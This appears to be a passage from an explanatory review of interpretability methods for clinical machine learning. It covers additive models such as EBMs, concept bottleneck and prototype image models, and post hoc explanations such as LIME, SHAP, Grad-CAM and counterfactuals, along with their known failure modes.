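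To choose the pairs, the algorithm first builds the best model it can from single features. It then ranks every possible pair of features by how well the pair accounts for the model's remaining errors, called residuals, and keeps the top-ranked pairs. The developers decide how many to keep by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.

Finally, the software centres each term by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. Suppose a cancer term is 0 for patients without cancer and +0.5 for patients with it, and 20% of patients have cancer. The average is 0.1, so the centred term is −0.1 without cancer and +0.4 with it, and the baseline rises by 0.1. Predictions stay the same, but deleting the centred term leaves the average log odds unchanged, whereas deleting the original term would have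 lowered them by 0.1. Caruana and colleagues describe this as removing a graph without biasing the predictions. This is exact only for the log odds, and the average probability can still shift a little. Centring also gives zero a useful meaning, because a contribution above zero raises a patient's risk relative to the baseline and one below zero lowers it.

The current form of the GA2M is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). Training adjusts each curve in very small steps so that the order of the features does not matter. Liyanage and Thayasivam note in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) that EBMs can now include terms for three features at once, but that the software omits these terms from its global charts. A developer who wants the whole model to be readable should therefore leave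 three-feature terms out of it.

### The pneumonia model

One of Caruana and colleagues' datasets covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia, 10.9% of whom died. The aim was to predict the risk of death, so that hospitals could admit the patients in danger and treat the others at home. The 46 features came from the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. Of the 1,035 possible pairs, cross-validation kept 10, which makes 56 terms in total. Caruana and colleagues would show a doctor all 56 as a scrolling list of graphs, each with a chart of how many patients have each value. (On one of these graphs, asthma lowers the risk of death.)

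The age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50. It then climbs slowly until the mid-sixties and quickly after that, passing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. The temperature curve is low between 36 and 40 °C, but a fever above 41.5 °C adds about one point. The table shows the risk calculation for two patients whose other terms are all zero. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%.

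| | Aged 86, fever above 41.5 °C | Under 50, no fever |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature | about +1.0 | 0 |
| Total log odds | about −0.85 | about −2.47 |
| Risk of death | about 30% | about 8% |

The contributions add up in log odds, so the fever raises the older patient's risk from 14% to 30% but would raise the younger patient's only from 8% to 19%.

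The term for age and cancer shows why it is useful to model pairs of features. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among patients with cancer, this term is highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients have childhood cancers that were never cured. Separate curves for age and cancer would add the same amount for cancer at every age.

All this makes the model readable in principle, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors read the graphs correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask for such a test.

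### Where reading breaks down

Caruana and colleagues' other model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it has 4,456 terms. Reading the graphs for all of them, at one a minute, would take more than 74 hours. In Lipton's terms, the model is still decomposable, since each graph has a meaning, but nobody could simulate it.

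Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever (40), in the past 12 months (19), in the past 6 months (10) and in the past 3 months (4), followed by large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. A doctor would recognise this patient from the list, but the six terms add only about 1.5 to the log odds, and going from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of nearly 5. The list is exact about each term it includes but omits about 70% of the total increase. Caruana and colleagues estimate that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a given patient, which is still a lot to read at the bedside.

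Even a single graph can mislead if the reader does not know how the hospital recorded the data. In the pneumonia records, a value of 0 often means that nobody took the measurement or that staff assumed it was normal. Most patients have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the curve gives them a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered every rate in that range as normal. The graph still has a line across that range, so a doctor who looked up a heart rate of 80 would get a number that is not based on any patients.

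Imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, can hide the problem. If a developer gives every untested patient the average urea level, these mostly healthy patients can lower the curve at that value. Chen and Tan (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, use EBM curves to detect such effects and work out why values are missing. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) reports from a survey that clinicians rely on the values they have and on their medical intuition, and recommends models that can handle missing values without imputation.

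*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) offers one such model. It replaces each curve with a few threshold rules, such as "bilirubin of 5.94 or more", and a missing value triggers no rule. When Zhao and Welsch hid half of the test values at random in three datasets, only one of them medical, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.052 for an EBM. They tested only random gaps, but hospital data are rarely missing at random, as the urea test shows. They also warn against treating the learned thresholds as diagnostic. The bilirubin threshold of 5.94 is far above the usual upper limit of 1.2 because the algorithm looks for groups at unusually high risk, not for the point where illness begins.

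Curves are also unreliable where there are few patients. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, were unsure about the second, and attributed the fall to chance. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a faster and better-founded way to calculate how much each curve would change if researchers collected new data and trained the model again. They average the trees instead of adding them up, which lets them derive confidence intervals mathematically, without retraining the model many times. Their theory assumes that the true curves have no sudden jumps, so it cannot fully settle whether a jump like the one at 86 is real.

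Correlated features can make an additive model's curves misleading even when the confidence intervals are narrow. Urea and creatinine both tend to rise when the kidneys fail, so a model could attribute most of the risk to either one, or divide it between them, and make nearly the same predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrated this with simulated data for which they knew the true formula. They trained one additive model on the three features that directly determined the outcome, and another with one of the three replaced by a correlated feature that had no direct effect. The prediction errors were 0.528 and 0.539, so comparing accuracy would hardly have revealed that the second model relied on a wrong feature. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different training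 algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models that contradict each other, and judged the tree-based ones the most trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues would rather show experts several good models than a single one. That seems sensible for an auditor, but comparing several models is too much to ask of a nurse.

Correlation also makes it risky to conclude that a model ignores a feature because its curve is nearly flat. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM that predicts income so that it would treat men and women more alike. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They consider this a success, but other features, such as marital status, may carry much of the same information.

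Lastly, the curves describe associations in the records, not what would happen if a doctor changed something. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining would alter the other curves, which could not happen if each one measured a fixed causal effect. Another patient in the readmission data had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last stay, including chemotherapy drugs and ondansetron, which treats the nausea they cause. Together, these contributions multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than four. The likely reason is an aggressive cancer that was not responding to treatment. Withholding the ondansetron would lower the predicted risk but leave the patient feeling sicker, much as a sedative could lower an eCARTv5 score.

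## Image models that reason through named findings or comparison cases

Doctors can read an additive model because they understand each of its features. A mammogram is also made of numbers, one for each pixel, but a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the risk of cancer. Rudin, Chen and colleagues point out that a model using only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Developers usually analyse images with neural networks, which turn pixels into a diagnosis through many layers of calculation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a heat map can show which part of the image mattered, but not what the network did with it. Developers can instead design the network so that its calculation passes through something a clinician recognises, either a named finding or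 a comparison with an earlier case.

### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named findings, then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ gives each finding a score, and $f$ turns the scores into the prediction $\hat{y}$. To train the model, developers need images that experts have labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

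Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people. The model predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-step scale from 0 to 3. Each of the ten findings was a bone spur, hardened bone or narrowing of the joint space at a particular place in the knee. Radiologists use the same findings to grade the disease, so this test favoured the method.

The bottleneck models had a root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a miss, of between 0.418 and 0.435 grades, depending on the training method. A standard network that predicted the grade directly from the image had an error of 0.441. One bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network.

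The model is still only partly readable. The first step, $g$, is a deep neural network, so a clinician can see the score for a bone spur but not how the network arrived at it. In the knee model, $f$ was a small neural network too. The researchers also dropped eight recorded findings, including bone cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays did not show them and the model could not learn them well. A radiologist who notices a cyst therefore cannot enter it into the model.

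### Correcting a finding during use

If the model reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image, the radiologist can change that one score, and the software recalculates the grade with $f$. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with radiologists' recorded readings, beginning with the findings whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

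No clinician used the system in this experiment. The simulation treated the recorded readings, most of them from a single radiologist, as the truth, whereas a hurried clinician might replace a correct score with a wrong one. A correction, like an additive model's curves, doesn't show what effect a treatment such as removing the bone spur would have.

The benefit of correcting findings depended on how the researchers had trained the two steps. They could train $f$ on the radiologists' readings (independent training), train it on the scores from a finished $g$ (sequential training), or train both steps at once (joint training). Joint training minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings, where λ is a chosen weight. The independent model gained most when the researchers corrected all ten findings. A joint model with a very low λ became slightly worse when given the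 correct findings.

Koh and colleagues also replaced $f$ with a linear formula, which is easier to read. The predictions were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Leakage

If correct findings make a prediction worse, the scores probably contained information besides the findings, which is called leakage. This can happen because a score is a decimal rather than a yes or no. In an invented example, $g$ might give a bone spur score of 0.81 to knees with a spur and mild arthritis, and 0.84 to those with a spur and severe arthritis. A clinician would read both scores as "probably a bone spur", but $f$ could use the small difference to tell mild arthritis from severe.

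In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in models trained on the same knee data. They trained models with only one finding and compared their predictions with those made from a radiologist's reading of that finding, without the image.

| Source of the findings | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
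| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologist's reading | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one finding, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and much better than even a perfect reading of that finding would allow. Its single score must have carried other information about the knee, though the screen would still label that score "bone spur".

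Training the steps separately, the remedy suggested by the table, does not always work, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to answer two questions about handwritten digits, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", using images that included neither digit, so the right answer was always no. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even, and it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still described the digit's shape, because some digits look more like a 4 than others do. Strict yes-or-no answers may not solve the problem either, because a modest number of random yes-or-no questions can together reveal a good deal about an image.

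Leakage undermines the explanation because a clinician can no longer read a score as the probability that the finding is present, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes. An auditor could also conclude that bone spurs matter more to the grade than they do. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage does not directly affect performance, so checking accuracy will not expose it. A better test is to replace the model's scores with the true findings, which removes the leaked information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a drop in accuracy after this correction as evidence that the model relied on leakage.

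A model restricted to an incomplete list of findings can lose a lot of accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage of extra information can be harmless under certain conditions. But *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that approximately meeting those conditions does not guarantee that corrections help.

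Verghese and colleagues mainly studied partial corrections, since a busy clinician will rarely check every finding. Each of their models used 50 named attributes of bird photographs, plus a separate channel for other information, and was trained to predict well once a person had corrected every attribute. Even so, in 91.2% of the correction orders they sampled, the average error at some point rose above its level before the first correction. One likely reason is that the models had not been trained on partly corrected lists. The increases were small, and a new training penalty on corrections that raised the error cut the share of affected orders to 51.4%.

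Less harm from corrections isn't necessarily progress, because a model that barely responds to corrections also does little harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and benefit of corrections separately on three sets of breast ultrasound images. Experts had described each lesion in six fields, such as shape and margin, using BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The study compared a model trained to limit the worst error after corrections with one trained to limit the average error. When both started from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case model showed less harm in all 21 comparisons, but its benefit fell by even more. Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment and found that the new penalty had made the predicted probabilities slightly worse before any correction, which makes later harm look smaller.

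The ultrasound result is closer to clinical use than the bird results, but it is not strong evidence. The corrections were again simulated, the 21 comparisons shared images and models, and on one of the three sets the models predicted every field less accurately than always guessing the most common value would have. A hospital considering such a model should ask how much corrections improve its predictions and how often they make them worse.

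### Comparing a mass with stored cases

Prototype models use stored examples in place of named findings. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one for masses that radiologists had already located on mammograms. It classifies the edge, or margin, of a mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer.

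The network first divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid and describes each square with 512 numbers. It compares every square with 11 prototypes, each of which is a patch from a real training image. If $d$ is the squared distance between the two descriptions, the similarity score is

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so a closer match gives a higher score. For each prototype, the model averages the nine best matches. It then adds up the weighted averages to score each type of margin. A radiologist can see the matching area beside the stored patch, along with the points it contributed.

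The last step calculates the malignancy score as 6 times the spiculated score, minus 10 times the indistinct score, minus 16 times the circumscribed score, and a fixed formula converts the result into a probability. Barnett and colleagues trained this step last and separately, so that the labels showing which masses were cancerous could not influence the margin scores. Training the two steps of a bottleneck model separately serves the same purpose.

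The researchers started with 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University. They excluded masses with obscured or microlobulated (finely scalloped) margins, leaving 516 images. An earlier prototype network, ProtoPNet, had seemed accurate on such images but often used areas outside the mass. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the researchers penalised the new model during training for matching prototypes elsewhere. For the other images, they used a rougher outline of the mass.

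| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Opaque network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 | – |
| AUC for malignancy | 0.84 | – | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Share of strongest matches inside the mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Share on the parts the radiologist marked | 0.41 | 0.24 | – | – |

The annotation kept the model's attention on the mass, but more than half of the strongest matching area still fell outside the parts the radiologist considered relevant. The test set had only 78 images, too few to show which model was more accurate. The radiologists also had more information than the model when they estimated malignancy.

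Barnett and colleagues argue that an unexplained probability would be of little use here because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so predictions of 5% and 95% both lead to a biopsy. An explanation might change the decision, but the researchers left a study with radiologists for later. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes at several scales to capture finer details of the mass's margin.

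### Similar to the model, or to a radiologist?

IAIA-BL uses its similarity scores to calculate its prediction, so the scores are perfectly faithful to the arithmetic. It is less clear which image features they reflect. A radiologist who sees two spiky margins side by side will assume that the spikes matched, but the model compared two lists of 512 numbers, which may be similar for another reason.

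Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that image regions ProtoPNet scores as similar can look very different to a person. When they added noise too faint to see to a bird photograph, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach. The network still named the right species, so an accuracy test would have missed the change.

Their other experiment is more worrying for hospitals because the problem can arise without anyone tampering with the images. The researchers JPEG-compressed the training pictures of half the species. When they tested the network on uncompressed pictures of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although a person could hardly tell the versions apart. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but the prototypes on the screen just showed birds. A hospital could create the same shortcut by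 storing its cancer cases in a different format from its other cases. Marking the margin, as Barnett and colleagues did, would not necessarily prevent this, because the traces can lie inside the marked area.

Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes. They found that training on altered images made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate. *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. Few developers run tests like this on medical models. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging in detail. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

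### Findings that software names

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) says that many developers now rely on automatically generated findings because expert labels are expensive. It warns that the links a model learns between findings may be clinically implausible.

One automatic method starts from a large image model that someone has already trained. Such a model represents each image as a list of numbers, and according to *Glyph* (2026), a single number typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network, rewrites the list as a much longer one, $z$, in which all but a few entries are zero. It learns to rebuild the original list from those few:

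$$\hat{x} = zW + b$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list, each row of $W$ is the pattern for one entry of $z$, and $b$ is a constant. Because the network can use only a few entries per image, each entry tends to represent one recognisable pattern, such as fluid around a lung. These patterns can become too narrow, so *Glyph* makes the first entries of $z$ represent broad concepts and later entries represent finer ones.

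The entries have no names, so a person or a model has to supply them. In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) represents each entry by the ten small tissue images that activate it most strongly, which a pathologist could inspect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe each entry from its top images and their accompanying data.

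A fluent description of a prototype is weak evidence that its name is right. *This looks like what?* raises this objection to descriptions written by language models. They describe what the language model finds in a picture and may miss what the image model used. If ten tissue samples all have large, dark nuclei, the description will probably mention the nuclei, but the image model may be using a darker stain that the samples share because they came from one laboratory. The images that activate a prototype most strongly also reveal little about what a weak activation means.

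Clinicians could check an entry's name by forward simulation, one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests. A pathologist would see the name and a set of new images, and predict which images activate the entry, including some that activate it only weakly. If the predictions are no better than chance, the name is useless, however sensible it sounds. Even a correct name only describes what the image model represents. To find out whether the entry affects a diagnosis, researchers have to change its value and see whether the diagnosis changes.

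## Explanations computed for opaque models

Most post hoc methods either change a model's inputs and record what happens to its output, or calculate the effect of a small change. They can therefore explain a model that wasn't designed to be readable. However, different methods measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
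|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One patient, and the model's predictions for many altered copies of that patient | A short list of features with weights | Which features matter most for patients close to this one? |
| SHAP | One patient, the model and a set of other patients for comparison | A credit for every feature | How can the difference between this prediction and the average one be divided among the features? |
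| Heat map | One image, the network's internal values and a chosen diagnosis | A coloured overlay | Which areas of the image raised the score for this diagnosis? |
| Counterfactual explanation | One patient, the model and a target output | A slightly different patient who would get that output | What is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the result? |

Suppose a model uses fever and old age to predict a patient's risk of death. It predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither, 20% for a patient with only one and 50% for a patient with both. A doctor wants to know why it predicts 50% for an old man with a fever.

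### LIME's local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software first describes the case as a set of items that can be present or absent, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image. It makes thousands of copies with random items removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for

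$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate formula and $\pi_x$ is the weight given to each copy. $L$ measures how badly the formula matches the model near this case, and $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

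The old man has four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best formula starts at 5% and adds 20 points for fever and 20 for old age, which gives 45%, while the model predicts 50%. If the copy with neither feature gets almost no weight, because it resembles him least, the formula gives each feature 30 points. Both are valid LIME explanations of the same prediction, and they differ because of a setting the doctor never sees.

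With real models, there are too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME takes a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits if the model's behaviour changes sharply close to the patient, and they suggest showing users how well the formula fits. The choice of items can also limit what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", LIME cannot explain the label by removing patches, because the tint is everywhere. A diagnosis that depended on the overall brightness of a scan would be just as hard to explain.

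### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to old age |
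|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Old age first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

With the 10% starting risk as the baseline, the credits add up correctly: 10 + 20 + 20 = 50. But either feature alone adds only 10 points. The other 20 points, half of the total rise, appear only when fever and old age occur together, and the credits hide this. A different model with risks of 10%, 30%, 30% and 50% would produce exactly the same credits with no effect of the combination at all. Removing the fever from the inputs would lower the old man's predicted risk to 20% in the first model and 30% in the second. An additive model with a pair term would show the difference. (On the log-odds scale, the combination accounts for about a quarter of the rise instead of half.)

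For any number of features, the credit to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already added, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only those are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

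Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get none. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit must not fall. LIME's usual weights can break the first condition, as with the 45% above, but a particular choice of weights makes its linear fit produce Shapley values.

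The proof establishes how to divide credit under these conditions, but it does not show that a doctor needs credit to be divided. Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain a sickness score that is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each a credit of +1, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. Yet removing the fever would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, so a doctor would be wrong to take the +1 to mean that the fever was making the score worse.

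Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over possible values of the unknown features. A common simplification treats the features as independent. The software may then combine one patient's high urea with another's normal creatinine, and the explanation will depend partly on the model's predictions for combinations that rarely occur in real patients. The 97 features of eCARTv5 have more than $10^{29}$ subsets, so software has to sample them or exploit the model's structure.

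### Heat maps

A heat map for a chest X-ray might colour the top of one lung red to explain a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the best-known ways to produce such a map. The method uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains many small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern appears.

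For every grid, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for pneumothorax would change if the grid's values rose slightly. The average gradient becomes the grid's weight, $\alpha_k$. The software then adds up the weighted grids, $A^k$, and sets any negative totals to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the resulting grid over the X-ray. The map is blurred because the grid has few squares, only 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so the map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis.

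Guided Backpropagation gives a sharper map by tracing gradients back to individual pixels and discarding negative ones along the way. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes from a blank baseline to the real one. Sharper maps can still fail to distinguish one label from another. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

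### Counterfactual explanations

One counterfactual explanation for the old man is "without the fever, your predicted risk would be 20%". Another is "if you were young, it would be 20%", which is equally true but which he cannot act on.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out a way to find such statements for larger models. The software searches for an altered patient $x'$ who gets the target output $y'$ and differs as little as possible from the real patient $x$:

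$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part penalises missing the target, and the software increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The distance $d$ is the sum of the changes to all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This favours changing only one or two features. In a test with a neural network that predicted diabetes from eight facts about women of Pima heritage, one explanation was that a woman would score 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3.

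Anyone can check this statement by entering the new value, much as the Dutch clinician entered an age of 70 for a fit 80-year-old. But the search treats features as independent, so it may change insulin without changing glucose. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defends treating features as independent when the explanation is for people who want to check their data or contest a decision, but concedes that doctors choosing a treatment may need a causal model. It also warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

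Useful counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images. The smallest change that alters a network's diagnosis is often a set of scattered pixel changes too faint to see, which doesn't help a radiologist understand the diagnosis.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can match an opaque model everywhere, because if one did, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which group a given patient is in.

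Even an explanation that always matches the model's output could reach it from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions".

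The argument works against any explanation meant to represent the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues largely concede this and require only that LIME be faithful near one patient. A better reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, the counterfactual about the old man's fever leaves out nearly everything about the model but is exactly right.

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use another exact but partial explanation, called an abductive explanation. This is a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. If the invented model raises an alert at 40%, fever and old age together guarantee an alert, but neither does alone. To find such a set, an algorithm can start with all the patient's features and drop them one by one, putting a feature back whenever the decision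 could change without it.

Sonna and Grastien ask whether a model relies on the symptoms that doctors treat as decisive. If a minimal set of features guarantees the diagnosis without including the decisive symptom, the model could have reached the diagnosis without it. An auditor can use this partial account to check for that, but it would be less useful to a nurse, since one patient can have several minimal sets and each may be long. Sonna and Grastien's definitions also cover only yes-or-no features.

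Rudin is right that an explanation cannot replace the model, but not every explanation contains a false statement. Her objection is strongest against LIME and heat maps, whose users get an approximation without knowing its error. The credit SHAP assigns to each feature can be mathematically exact and still mislead a doctor who mistakes it for the effect of removing that feature.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

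Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two simple tests of whether a heat map depends on the network it is meant to explain. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until none were left. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that stays the same in either case cannot show what the original network learned.

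When the model's weights were randomised, the maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed. Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the original bird after several layers had been randomised, though their pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges attract people's attention, so such maps will look sensible whether or not they are accurate.

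Later work made the verdicts on some methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A photograph of one bird may be a poor test, because the bird is the obvious thing to highlight whether the network is trained or random.

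The result also seems to depend on the network. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to three chest X-ray networks and repeated the weight test. For one network, the correlation between maps before and after randomisation was 0.51, a marginal failure. For the other two it was 0.26 and −0.16. A hospital should therefore run the test on its own model instead of relying on a method's reputation. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misdescribe the network.

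### Heat maps and the site of disease

Many medical researchers judge a heat map by whether it highlights the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on two public sets of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). The test images included 246 with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia, on which experts had marked the affected area. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve. It approaches 1 when a map covers the whole diseased area and nothing else.

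| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average area for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heat map (a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The third row comes from averaging the marked areas in earlier images, without looking at the patient's X-ray. For pneumonia, only XRAI did better than this average. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both sets of images, while Guided Backpropagation passed. Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, even XRAI's two maps had a similarity of only 0.64, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to locate the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network if a hospital wants to know where the disease is.

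*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. All seven were worse than the radiologists at locating the conditions, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident.

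These studies show that heat maps locate disease poorly, but they are weaker evidence about whether the maps show what the network relied on. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that a doctor has already put in. A faithful map would then highlight the drain and score lower for locating disease than an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung.

More recently, Zain and colleagues compared 1,528 maps with boxes that at least two of three radiologists had agreed on. When the networks were right, at most 15% of a map's weight fell inside the box. For some wrong predictions, the maps still concentrated on a real abnormality more than chance would explain. In one network, the maps highlighted about half of the findings that the network had missed. A reviewer who approved predictions because the map was in the right place would have approved many errors.

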